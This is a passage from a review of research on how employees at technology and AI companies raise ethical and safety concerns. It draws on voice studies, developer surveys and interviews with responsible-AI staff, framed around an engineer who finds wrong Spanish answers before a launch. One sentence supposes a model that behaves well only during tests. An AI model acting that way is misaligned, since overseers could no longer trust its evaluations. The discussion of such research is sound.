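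The effect also complicates the advice to find allies. Colleagues who share the engineer's concern strengthen her case if they have agreed who will raise it and when. If they have only complained about it to each other, each of them knows the others are aware of it, and they may be less likely to raise it in the launch meeting.

### How managers react

Many employees say they don't speak up because they fear repercussions. Research by Ethan Burris, a management researcher, suggests that this fear is at least partly justified, according to his university, UT Austin (2009). *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared "challenging" voice, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, with "supportive" voice, which defends them.

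Burris began with a field study of store managers and their supervisors in 281 restaurants, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Topic: Upward Communication*, a summary of the paper. Employees who challenged existing practice tended to get worse performance ratings. Weaker employees may complain more, so the field study couldn't show that the challenging caused the ratings. Burris therefore added two experiments. In one, 45 business students and working professionals played the part of a manager and read about an employee who spoke up in one way or the other. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a worse performer, and were less likely to accept the challenger's ideas. In the other, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a new music department in a chain of bookshops. Again, those who challenged got lower ratings and less support for their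 ideas.

These results compare people who challenge with people who support, whereas the engineer is deciding whether to object or keep quiet. A different study of restaurant managers that Burris worked on found that people who speak up are generally seen as better employees, according to Florida International University. The findings are compatible if managers like to hear from their staff but prefer to hear agreement. That would be a reason for the engineer to present her request as a defence of the company's existing launch tests, though this is an extrapolation from Burris's results.

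Managers' confidence in their own ability also affects how they treat input from staff. *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014) found in a field study that managers who doubted their ability to do their job were less likely to ask for input, and that their staff spoke up less. In an experiment, participants who were made to feel less capable in a manager's role asked for less input, were harsher in judging an employee who spoke up and were less willing to adopt the employee's suggestion. The paper attributes this to defensiveness. The engineer's manager may therefore react badly to the five wrong answers she reports because they suggest that he forgot to test in Spanish, even if he accepts that they are wrong.

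NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) describes two later studies that support the idea that leaders feel threatened. Troy Smith and colleagues surveyed 315 pairs of leaders and followers in China three times over six weeks. They also asked 528 adults in the United States to imagine being a corporate leader, and randomly varied how the employee in the scenario behaved. In both studies, leaders were less inclined to give power to an employee who challenged them. This is a serious drawback for an engineer who may need to ask for something again next year.

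The one exception was that leaders did not feel threatened by a challenge from an employee who also gave them a lot of help, for example with a heavy workload. This result appeared in two countries and with two methods, which makes it one of the more useful findings for a rank-and-file engineer. If she has spent the previous month helping her manager get the launch ready, he may be more willing to hear that the Spanish version should wait. But she could also end up like the tempered radicals who put off raising concerns until they had earned more credit, and she has only two weeks before launch.

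In a field study and an experiment with nearly 1,000 professionals in the United States and India, managers who asked for more input were less likely to reward employees for giving it, according to Maryland Smith (2022). An employee who offers a solution on request seems only to be answering a question, and so looks less proactive than if they had offered it unprompted. An engineer who wants credit for spotting a problem might do better to raise it before a manager asks, though one who mainly wants to avoid trouble may still prefer to wait for an invitation.

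### Vignettes, students and careers

Almost everyone in these experiments was dealing with a stranger, or with a situation they would leave within about an hour. An engineer and her manager may have worked together for three years. If her earlier warnings were right, he may take a new one more seriously than a participant would take a paragraph about an unknown employee, but he may take it less seriously if he has long found her tiresome. An experiment with one scenario cannot show which is more common, and six weeks of surveys can't show much more.

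Participants in McNamara's experiment also would not lose a visa, unvested shares or a promotion by refusing to build the cheating software. Even so, 42 of the 105 professionals said they would build it, although 100 of the 105 had said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation. People with a salary at stake might be more willing to build such software, but they might also refuse more often if they could see the customers it would affect. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people intended to do, and say they used a remote questionnaire partly because people in early interviews were uncomfortable discussing their own decisions at work.

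Vignettes also limit what a person can do. McNamara's participants could choose one of two options or "unsure", while the insurance engineer has several more options and can ask a friend in the legal department what happened last time before she chooses.

Students are easy to recruit, but they may not respond as employees would. In the vignette about cheating software, 19% of students were willing to build it, compared with 40% of professionals. The two groups also differed in age, in how the researchers recruited them and in how many had heard of the Volkswagen case, so work experience may not explain the gap. Whatever the reason, testing only students would have underestimated the professionals' willingness. It is therefore reassuring that Hussain and colleagues repeated their experiment with working adults, and that Smith and colleagues surveyed real leaders and their staff.

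### Getting it fixed

Experiments by Burris and by Fast's team measured whether people would take up a suggestion. That outcome is closer to an actual repair than a performance rating is, but no product changed as a result, and a manager who accepts an idea in an experiment doesn't have to find an engineer to build it.

In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues analysed more than two million reports that employees of publicly traded American companies had made through internal reporting systems. Managers were more likely to believe and act on second-hand reports, in which an employee passes on what others have said, than on first-hand ones. The records alone can't explain this, since people may pass on only the more serious complaints, so the researchers ran a series of experiments to investigate. The finding gives an engineer who fears her manager's reaction some reason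 to think that a colleague could report the problem for her without weakening the case. However, a company could act on her report without changing any code.

Two months after their experiment, Nahar and colleagues emailed 25 of the participants to ask whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described fairly concrete steps, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, adding safety checks before training a model, and rewriting a product's terms and conditions to set out safeguards. Of the three who had read plain stories, one had a vague intention to use AI more responsibly, one had changed nothing, and one had plans but had not acted on them. Nine replies are too few to compare the two groups, and people who had done something were probably more likely to answer. Some of the steps may also have done little for anyone outside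 the company, since new terms and conditions do not make a model's answers more accurate.

A large company could run a much better test using reviews it already carries out. Microsoft does nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews a year. It could show sticky stories to a random half of the teams filling in the questionnaire, then count how many teams in each half changed their product before launch. If 20% of teams normally make a change, a trial of that size would probably detect a rise to 25%. The company would need to record what each team changed, so that it did not count a new disclaimer the same as a corrected answer about insurance cover. To find out whether customers were better off, it would also have to check how often the products still gave wrong answers after launch.

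## Surveys of software engineers with ethical concerns

Most evidence about what engineers do when a product worries them comes from asking them. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on, what they did about it and how it ended. They collected 115 survey responses between May and August 2022, and also interviewed 21 of the respondents.

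Much research on technology ethics covers only the biggest companies, but this survey included 42 respondents at firms with fewer than 100 staff and 35 at firms with at least 1,000. Only one interviewee was working for a Big Tech company at the time. Most interviewees were contractors, worked for firms that sell software to other businesses, or wrote software for companies outside the technology industry. Respondents had been coding for 17 years on average.

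Widder and colleagues left "ethical" undefined because studies limited to one principle, such as fairness, can miss broader concerns. Seventeen respondents wrote about military uses of their work, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance.

### From a bug to the whole business

The study sorts these concerns by how much of the company's plans the engineer questions. The engineer may object to a bug, a requested feature, a whole product, or the company's reason for existing.

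One interviewee found a bug that affected the safety of construction cranes. There had been several high-profile crane accidents, and everyone was nervous about whether the company's simulations were correct. When he reported the problem, the company investigated thoroughly and traced it to a data entry error.

The same man fared much worse when he objected to a feature. A client who assessed properties for insurance wanted him to round down the properties' GPS coordinates. He realised that this could wrongly deny some people flood insurance, which mattered to him because he had lost belongings in a flood. He suggested that the software give a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary, so that somebody would check them. The client told him she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, so he quit.

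A consultant at a marketing firm objected to a model that would help a client profit from high-interest loans by finding people likely to take on more debt than they could sustain. The client was paying to find those people, so better code would not have resolved the objection.

Another interviewee, who worked on fraud prevention at a payday lender, objected to payday lending but not to preventing fraud. He saw no point in raising his objection with the founders, because he would in effect have been asking them to close the company, and he expected them to reply, "Alright, leave, I guess."

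Widder and colleagues conclude that concerns are harder to resolve when they threaten more of what the organisation wants. Most of the cases fit, but some requests failed even though they didn't threaten the business. One engineer suggested that her team's virtual reality product should offer a choice of skin colours and work for people with one hand, as a well-known rival did, and was told that nobody had asked for it. Another wanted an app that tracked workers' locations to switch itself off when they left the site. His manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but refused because the change was too much work. It seems to matter just as much whether the fix is easy and whether somebody powerful already wants it, as somebody happened to in the crane engineer's case.

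The insurance engineer's manager will therefore see her five wrong answers as a bug only if he thinks the assistant is supposed to work in Spanish. If he regards Spanish as an extra, he may also tell her that nobody asked for it. A researcher at an AI laboratory who thinks that nobody should build more capable models is in a position closer to that of the man at the payday lender, although if her laboratory advertises a commitment to safety, she can at least quote it.

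### What they tried

The clearest success at changing a project's direction came from a machine learning researcher on a project to identify people in pictures by their faces. He worried about bias and surveillance, so he wanted the team to build face verification instead, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He raised these concerns, but argued mainly that the team was understaffed and verification was easier. His managers agreed. His approach largely fits Dutton and Ashford's description of issue selling.

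Another interviewee had less success quoting the organisation's own values. This person had helped build an application that matched people with jobs, and thought nobody was vetting the employers properly. They cited the organisation's code of ethics and pressed senior managers to investigate or shut the project down. The interviewee recalled a director saying that the aid sector was small and that the interviewee's career in it was "pretty much over".

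Open confrontation sometimes worked. An engineer working on hospital software believed that a rushed update would put patients at risk, so he refused to do it and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. The effect of an ultimatum depends on how badly the company needs the person giving it, and one interviewee thought that managers would take it more seriously from a large group.

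Other respondents resisted quietly. One, whose employer wanted to get past spam filters, deliberately built something that worked badly. Another only pretended to have finished the task. People often did this while looking for another job, after deciding that they had no chance of changing anything. Bad work may slow down a harmful feature, but the managers never learn that anyone objected, and may give the task to a better programmer. Asking for a different project has a similar weakness, as one respondent who did so noted that they hadn't contributed to the project but hadn't stopped it.

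Resigning or refusing work had mixed results. The engineer who had objected to tracking workers was a contractor, and heard that the client cancelled the project after he left. He thought a resignation can make a consulting firm look unable to manage its work. The consultant on the debt model was the only person there with serious software skills, and doubted that the firm could deploy it alone. But someone who turned down a contract on ethical grounds found that the company hired another developer instead, and wondered whether it would have been better to take the job and do it badly. An engineer on a large in-house team usually has no client to alarm and is easier to replace than the consultant, so her resignation is less likely to stop a project.

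These efforts were also hard on the people who made them. The man who had objected to the GPS rounding became anxious and depressed, and on later projects he tried not to get too involved, so that he could leave easily if someone asked him to do something unethical. An engineer who keeps her distance will probably notice fewer problems and have less influence when she does notice one, so raising a concern can backfire in a way that a company's records would never show. Some people found ways to feel less isolated. One searched the staff directory for colleagues with similar worries and started a reading group.

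### Money, visas and friendly bosses

Many respondents said they found it hard to act because of money. Some had families to support, and one interviewee said that people with dependants or medical conditions can convince themselves they have no choice. Those who did act often had some financial security, such as savings, few debts or parents who would take them in. One had received life insurance money after their father died and no longer strictly needed the salary.

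An interviewee who discussed H-1B visas said that Indian engineers who lose their jobs often have to take whatever work is available before their time runs out. He said he would leave a job only if he had another lined up. These accounts support part of Hirschman's theory, that people with somewhere else to go are freer to object, but they don't show whether managers listen to such people more.

Workplace culture had a less predictable effect. Respondents found it easier to raise concerns where they trusted managers and could get time with executives, as Dutton's work would suggest. But several said a friendly boss made it harder. One interviewee said working remotely helped, because he felt less connected to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion.

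Contractors also had to keep clients happy, since an offended client might not hire them again. Some nonprofit organisations faced financial pressure too, because they answered to donors more than to the people they were meant to help. Another interviewee had worked for a company that sold user data to advertisers when it was desperate for revenue, and thought that almost any business would do something uncomfortable rather than close down.

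Some of this may have worsened since 2022. The crane engineer remembered that every developer he knew kept working through the 2008 financial crisis, and argued that people with such secure careers had a duty to be stubborn about ethics. In early 2026, the technology news site IT Brew quoted Andrew Duca, a software founder, who said developers now wonder whether they could find another job at all. Duca also thought that high pay keeps most of them quiet. This is one founder's impression, but if he is right, resigning may now be harder than the 2022 interviews suggest.

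### Who speaks up and who feels heard

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners in August 2024 and January 2025. Respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so they were less likely to need a grievance to motivate them. About 37% were developers, and the others included data scientists, testers and project managers.

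Of the 217, 123 thought that their employer's software raised at least some ethical concerns. Olson and colleagues asked this group what they could do about it:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does your employer value your opinions on ethical issues? | 75 of 123 felt that it did |
| Could you intervene when you noticed an issue? | 30 of 121 said rarely or never |
| Did you give your view to more senior colleagues? | 23 of 122 said rarely or never |
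| Did sharing your view influence the final product? | 31 of 116 said rarely or never |

Nearly three quarters of those who answered the last question believed that they had influenced the product more often than "rarely". This is much more encouraging than the 2022 interviews. Some of the influence may be imaginary, since respondents could easily credit a change to their own comment in a meeting. Many of the issues were also smaller than payday lending. Respondents often described excessive data collection or products that didn't work with screen readers, problems a company can fix without giving up its business.

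People who shared their views more often also reported more influence. The influence could easily have come first, because people tend to keep talking to managers who listen. The correlation therefore doesn't show that an engineer would gain influence by speaking up more.

Women were more likely than men to share their views with senior colleagues and to feel that the company valued them. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to say that their views changed the product. Olson and colleagues conclude that practitioners from marginalised groups notice more ethical issues and feel more able to deal with them. This is surprising because one might expect people in less secure positions to keep quiet.

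The sample makes this hard to interpret. Sixty-two respondents were white men from the Global North and 61 were Black women from the Global South, so race, sex and region overlap almost completely. A third of all respondents lived in Africa. The differences might come from any of these characteristics, from the kinds of company that hire in each region, or from how people in different countries use a rating scale. Ability to intervene differed significantly only by nationality and country of residence. The results don't show that a Black woman in Chicago finds it easier to challenge her manager than a white man on the same team does.

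The results on priorities may be more useful to the insurance engineer. Of 22 people who said that their employer put release deadlines first when developing features, 14 thought that this got in the way of ethical considerations. But 103 of 180 respondents said that high standards, including safety and accessibility, came first. If people at her company like to think that they put high standards first, she could describe the Spanish tests as quality control without mentioning ethics.

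### Regret and compliance

An engineer who has spoken up may still have to decide what to do when her manager tells her to go ahead. In mid-2024, Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the surrounding Bay Area about this decision, and reported the results in *A New Digital Divide?* (2025). Miklian works at the University of Oslo and Hoelscher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo.

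More than half of the developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The researchers also asked what developers would do if pressured to restrict people's freedoms, for example by being asked to create a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens. In response, 74% said they would still build the feature, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. IT Brew reported this as three quarters of software developers being willing to build a feature that restricts human freedoms.

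The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Much ordinary security software, such as a log of who entered a building, *could* be used to surveil citizens, so a developer might agree to build it without expecting to harm anyone. The 74% also seems to include people who would have used voice by objecting before they did the work. One of the possible answers was to do the work "without significant objection", and more than half of the developers in social media and advertising technology chose it, a higher share than in other sectors.

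The question's wording probably matters a lot. In McNamara's experiment, only 40% of professional developers were willing to build software that cheats an emissions test, which is much more obviously wrong. Neither figure measures what people do at work. Miklian and Hoelscher also describe a question about whether developers had felt such pressure and how they responded, but their compliance figures are for the imagined case. Real compliance could be higher, because refusing in a survey has no consequences, or lower, because an engineer at work can suggest an alternative, as the researcher on the face recognition project did.

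At small start-ups, 38% of developers thought their product was doing society more harm than good, compared with 11% at large firms. Start-ups made up about 15% of the sample, or roughly 60 people, so the 38% is only about two dozen developers. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that start-ups may try riskier ideas or have fewer resources to prevent harm, but that staff at large firms may also be more cautious about admitting harm. Across the whole sample, 81% said the chief executive's or founder's personal beliefs had at least a fair amount of influence on products.

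### How far the samples can be compared

| Survey | People | How they came to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Widder and colleagues | 115 engineers, mostly in North America and Europe | Answered public invitations, some in forums on software ethics |
| Olson and colleagues | 217 practitioners, a third of them living in Africa | Took paid work on Prolific, partly under demographic targets |
| Miklian and Hoelscher | 421 developers in the Bay Area, 60% at large technology firms | Answered a smartphone survey by the research firm RIWI |

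None of these surveys used a random sample of software engineers, let alone of engineers who build AI. The problem is most serious for the 2022 study, because people chose to answer a survey about ethical concerns. Someone who reported a dangerous bug and saw it fixed that afternoon may never have thought of it as an ethical concern, so easy successes are probably missing. Widder and colleagues say their results can't show how common any concern is. Their interviews show that an ultimatum can make a hospital software company reconsider an update, but not how likely another ultimatum is to do the same.

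The two later surveys are better suited to counting, but only of opinions. The researchers did not check whether the product had changed or ask managers for their version in either survey. A more useful survey would ask a random sample of engineers about the most recent problem they noticed, whatever its size, and then follow what happened to it, so that the results included dull cases as well as memorable ones.

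### Asking people who build AI

Selling and Strimling (2026), in *Shaping AI from within*, review research on AI developers' power and values and call it limited and often contradictory. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports on a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing equity.

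These reasons match what people said in 2022, except that they now include company shares as well as salaries and visas. The 82% is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so it would include someone who didn't correct a colleague's exaggerated sales demonstration. It also counts a person who kept quiet once and spoke up twenty times. The result depends heavily on whom the agency counted as an AI worker and how it found them.

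AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of employees in AI, has designed a more careful survey with Coventry University. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks about barriers to speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI includes trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer, to screen out impostors without identifying anyone. Respondents needn't name their employer, which may encourage frightened people to take part but will make it harder to compare companies. People who already distrust their employer may also be more likely to respond. A related post, *Call on AI Companies*, reports from interviews that many staff at the leading AI companies don't know, understand or trust their employer's procedures for reporting problems.

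Even a perfect survey of software engineers would only partly apply to AI safety, because the concerns only partly overlap. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed the concerns of nearly 4,000 AI researchers and found that most were about everyday uses of AI and relatively few were about human extinction. An engineer who worries about misalignment may therefore find fewer colleagues who agree with her than one who worries about privacy or wrong medical advice.

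Evidence of a problem is also often less clear in AI safety work. The crane engineer could point to a simulation that was wrong, and his company could trace the error to its source. A researcher who suspects that a model behaves well only during tests may have a few ambiguous transcripts, and her managers can disagree about whether anything is wrong without being careless or greedy. Few of the engineers in these surveys describe having to persuade anyone of a problem like that. More often, they and the people who had asked for the software knew exactly what it would do.

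## Interview and field studies of AI ethics and safety staff

Some companies pay staff to find out what an AI product might do wrong and to persuade its makers to fix it. These staff include the ethics owners from section one and testers who try to make models misbehave. An engineer without such a job can learn from them because, like her, they must persuade product managers, usually without the power to overrule them. She will probably have less success, since she has to fit this in around her own work.

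Deng and colleagues' August 2026 review gives the broadest account of such work. Most of the 161 studies it covers relied on interviews, and more than 120 mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Staff describe teams that are too small, deadlines set by product teams, and managers who push back when a safeguard would cost money or delay a launch.

The 120 studies are less conclusive than they seem, because many researchers talked to people who care about responsible AI, and employees in almost any department will say that theirs deserves more money. Executives have less reason to complain, but a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them in the United States and Europe found that their companies also struggled to put published guidelines on responsible AI into practice.

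Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research. Microsoft sells AI and would benefit from evidence that the industry is becoming more responsible, so the review's claims about progress warrant more caution than its claims about obstacles. All nine authors had also published studies that qualified for the review, so they know the field well but were partly summarising their own work.

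### What improved after 2023

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers often met developers who had never thought of fairness as part of their job. Some discovered bias in their models by accident or discussed it only informally. Others tested for it only after someone outside the company complained. Many had never heard of the free software toolkits that measure whether a model works worse for some groups of people.

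In studies from 2023 onwards, more companies have set procedures for fairness testing, staff with responsible AI in their job titles, and compulsory checklists or internal audits. Developers use the toolkits and adapt them to their own products. Some staff now have performance targets that include the quality of their documentation, whereas earlier they mostly wrote it because they thought somebody should.

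Most of these comparisons are between people interviewed around 2020 and different people interviewed around 2024. The later group may look better partly because companies had hired specialists by then, and researchers interviewed those specialists. Vaast, whose work the review covers, avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in both 2020 and 2023. Those practitioners also thought that people had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

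A 2023 study in the review found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. In finance, healthcare and recruitment, companies often formally required fairness testing but didn't assign it to anyone with the right expertise. The insurance engineer could similarly get a rule requiring tests in Spanish, then find that nobody on the team reads Spanish.

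Start-ups still find all this harder than large companies do. They put survival first and have no dedicated team (see section one), and Winecoff and Watkins (2022) trace some of the pressure to investors and clients. Their paper, *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, draws on interviews with 23 people at 20 early-stage American start-ups. Many said they tested their models rigorously, but that investors and clients either couldn't judge this or didn't care. Two recalled investors dismissing their presentations as "science projects" or "high school projects". The entrepreneurs responded by marketing their products with the same vague talk of AI that annoyed them in their competitors, while trying to keep up their own standards inside the company.

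The interviewees were describing their own integrity, so they may have overstated it. But an engineer at a company like theirs could convince the founder and still not get the tests she wants, because the next investor won't ask about them.

### Four arguments that win support

Practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe four main ways of getting managers to support responsible AI work. One is to make the work easy. A check that runs inside the team's existing tests requires very little from a manager, especially if its output includes what each result means and what to do about it. This resembles Shlegeris's advice to his ten insiders, and it suits engineers particularly well because they can often build the check before asking anyone for anything.

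Another strategy is to appeal to long-term profit. Practitioners tell senior managers that customers' trust, a good reputation and fewer lawsuits will eventually repay the cost. Many named this strategy as one of their main ones.

Customer demand is a more immediate commercial argument. In two of the studies, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once staff could show that customers wanted it. If a colleague in sales has just lost a contract because the insurance assistant is unreliable in Spanish, his account of the loss may win the engineer more support for fixing it than any forecast about the company's reputation.

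Practitioners also cite regulation, including laws that have not yet taken effect, to justify their work. Managers could accept the European Union's data protection law and its AI Act as reasons for the work without sharing the practitioners' ethical views. The review describes this argument as particularly powerful, but its evidence is mostly the accounts of people who had used it.

Profit arguments can end in ethics washing. Suppose the insurance engineer convinces her director that wrong answers in Spanish would embarrass the company. The easiest way to prevent embarrassment may be to publish a page about the company's commitment to customers who speak other languages. Her argument would have helped produce that page, and she might then find it harder to ask for tests, because the director could say the company had dealt with the matter. The review cites two studies in which companies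 adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, and another in which they followed ethical practices only where these suited the business. Practitioners thought profit arguments tended to produce superficial compliance.

Arguments from regulation carry a similar risk. American employers responded to vague laws against discrimination by creating personnel procedures. Courts came to accept these procedures as evidence that an employer had taken proper care, even when they hadn't changed how it treated its staff. Deng and colleagues think something similar may be starting in responsible AI. An engineer can make this less likely by asking, instead of for a commitment or a process, for something specific that is hard to fake, such as a maximum rate of wrong answers in each language.

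### Ethics owners and ethics entrepreneurs

In the late 2010s, companies began making particular employees responsible for ethics. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd wrote about these "ethics owners" in 2019, and Moss and Metcalf published a follow-up report in 2020. According to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023), Metcalf, Moss and boyd identified in their 2019 paper three habits of thought that worked against ethics owners. Technology companies tended to assume that every problem has a technical solution, that the most talented people should decide, and that the market should judge products. Some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" and not to search for bias that nobody had noticed.

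Ali and colleagues conducted the 25 interviews that section one described through a Stanford summary around 2022. They contacted more than 150 people, but many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the most secretive companies are probably underrepresented. Most interviewees had ethics jobs but little authority. Adapting DiMaggio's idea, the researchers call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to create demand for their own work. They faced three obstacles in doing so.

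Launches took priority, and product managers decided whether there was time or money for a fairness evaluation or a better dataset. Ethics staff sometimes had to persuade them to pay for these from the product's budget. Consultation worked much better when a team approached ethics staff at the design stage, while it could still change direction. In several cases, ethics staff thought the feature should not use AI at all, which is difficult to suggest shortly before launch.

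The results of ethics work were also hard to measure, and the companies rewarded people for improving metrics. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to show that leaving harmful content alone would lose the company more money than slowing its spread. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. When ethics staff gave engineers a tool for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they needed, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. The insurance engineer can at least count wrong answers, but a manager could still find 2.5% acceptable if no one has agreed on a limit.

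Frequent reorganisations also made the work harder. The same intern had three bosses in three months and no good way to find out what earlier staff had tried. Ethics staff relied on personal relationships, and each reorganisation could end several of them at once.

They coped with these problems in a few ways. One man, whom the researchers call Dave, would first find out who had the most influence on a product team. He then worked with the team's manager and an engineer who knew the team to decide who needed to be there when he presented his results. A woman they call Kate learned each team's jargon and rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics". She told people she was there to help them make a better product, and found that everyone could agree with that. Others automated their tools so that product teams had less to do. Much depended on who was on the team. The interviewees reported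 some successes with these methods, but also teams that ignored them, became defensive, or tried to hand all the work back.

Responsible AI staff probably had less reach than their own accounts suggest. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

Because so much depended on individuals, they also took the risks. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected that he would have to tell a team to cancel a launch, and he saw no protection for himself if he did. Several interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure. This seems to conflict with Olson and colleagues' survey, which found that such people felt more able to raise problems, but the two findings could both be true if they speak up more often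 and also suffer more for it.

Some of what the interviewees described has since changed. Only a few of them worked at companies with compulsory assessments at the start of a project and a committee for sensitive uses, which is roughly the system Microsoft runs today. Reorganisations are still common, and Google's responsibility team went through one this August.

### How a safeguard reaches a product

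Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, asked whether AI ethics work changes products. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people in the United States who did this work at eight technology companies. Five of the interviewees were contractors or volunteers.

The interviewees described how a safeguard becomes routine:

1. The ethics team picks a product that many people use, or one with a problem that is easy to fix.
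2. It builds a measurement for that product and checks that it is useful.
3. It packages the measurement so that other teams can use it without help.
4. It builds the measurement into software that every team already uses, such as the system for comparing two versions of a product.

After that, engineers see a fairness score next to their business figures whether or not they asked for one. Release reviews also began as optional, and one interviewee remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. Senior managers made the reviews compulsory once teams were used to them.

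Products didn't necessarily change as a result. An interviewee whose team had got its fairness measure into the company's testing system said that getting people to act on it was a separate problem. Another, at a company with clear ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure, joined a major project three months before launch and summed up the team's message as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Measuring a problem rarely threatens anybody, but fixing it can delay a launch or remove a feature that the sales team wants.

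Sometimes ethics staff got part of what they asked for. One team wanted to block certain sensitive requests to a new generative AI product. The product team refused to limit the feature it was most excited about, but accepted the stricter rules elsewhere in the system.

Staff were most persuasive when they could describe a problem in one of three ways:

| Presented as | What staff reported | What it left out |
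|---|---|---|
| A legal requirement | One company lawyer could overrule any number of unhappy executives | Work on explaining models to users, which lost resources to compliance |
| A matter of product quality | Product teams cooperated if the change also helped users or sales | Problems that affect small groups of users |
| A crisis | Ethics staff could change models quickly, with fewer objections | Anything that hadn't yet gone publicly wrong |

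The limits of the quality argument matter to the insurance engineer because, if 3% of customers use the assistant in Spanish, fixing it for them will hardly move the overall satisfaction score. An engineer at a social media company met this problem when he proposed promoting local civic content, and the product team objected that so little content would not affect its main goals. The insurance engineer might do better to argue that the assistant doesn't do what the company advertises, which is true regardless of how many people notice.

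Crises often produce hasty fixes. One company broke several of its other systems by blocking a list of words before some public demonstrations. But changes made in a crisis can also last. One engineer built a way to distinguish kinds of sensitive content during a tense period, and it later grew into a permanent project.

The title is a play on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product a company can usefully release. Ahlawat and colleagues think companies were doing about as much ethics work as a regulator, a paying customer or a journalist would notice. The ethics staff were also easy to cut. Several interviewees lost their jobs before or after the interviews, and one company laid off a senior ethics employee, then informally asked someone else to continue some of the work as a volunteer. A keen engineer should be wary of such an offer, because it gives her an ethics owner's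 duties without the time or the job title.

### Why interviews can't show that a tactic worked

Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed admitted that they couldn't really see how product teams made their final decisions. They couldn't tell whether what they had said caused what happened next.

Even someone who watched every decision could be misled, because people choose their tactics to fit the problem. Suppose that ethics staff make 100 proposals, 60 of them cheap to carry out and 40 expensive. Managers accept 70% of the cheap ones and 20% of the expensive ones, and pay no attention to how anyone presents them. Staff find it natural to describe cheap fixes as quality improvements, and mostly do. With these invented numbers, the results would look like this:

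| How staff presented the proposal | Cheap proposals accepted | Expensive proposals accepted | All proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| As product quality | 35 of 50 | 2 of 10 | 37 of 60 (62%) |
| In some other way | 7 of 10 | 6 of 30 | 13 of 40 (33%) |

Talking about quality seems to almost double the chance of success, although it has no effect. Staff looking back on their careers would sincerely recommend it, and a researcher interviewing them would hear the same advice at every company.

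Interviewers also tend to hear from people who are still in the field and willing to talk. Ahlawat and colleagues reduced this bias by including people who had left the field within the previous three years. They did not interview the product managers who made the decisions, some of whom might have said they were going to fix the problem anyway.

Interviews are much better at showing that something can happen than at measuring its average effect. One clear case in which a company with a formal release procedure told its ethics staff that their findings didn't matter proves that such a procedure doesn't guarantee influence. To learn how much a procedure helps on average, a company could introduce it to its product teams in random order and compare the teams that already had it with those still waiting. The companies that gradually made their reviews compulsory could have done this with little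 extra effort.

### Designers' soft resistance

Employees without an ethics job have to work more indirectly. For *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work*, Wong (2021) interviewed designers and researchers at large American technology companies and observed their meetups. These employees' job is to make products work well for users, but some also tried to change their companies' values.

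Wong sorts their tactics by purpose. Some were meant to give designers room to address questions of values at all. Others made those values visible and relevant to colleagues, and the most ambitious tried to change the company's processes and priorities. At the insurance company, a designer might start by including Spanish-speaking customers in her next round of user research, which she could do without approval. She could then play the product manager a recording of a confused customer. If that went well, she could propose that every future research plan list the languages customers speak.

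Wong calls this resistance "soft" because it mostly relies on the industry's own ways of thinking. For example, designers may describe a neglected group of users as an untapped market. Unlike the engineers in the last section, who deliberately wrote bad software, Wong's designers were doing their jobs properly, and their managers could see the results.

Wong thinks these tactics can bring about real change but doesn't measure how often they do. Many such efforts probably improve one product without changing the company's priorities. *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (2024) recommends that designers plan their soft resistance so that it adds up to something larger, but acknowledges that bigger changes may have to come from management.

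According to *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025), making values and ethics work visible can give it legitimacy but can also bring surveillance or unwanted attention, and some employees are more vulnerable to that than others. An engineer on a work visa, for example, might reasonably show her Spanish results to two trusted colleagues before posting them in a company-wide channel.

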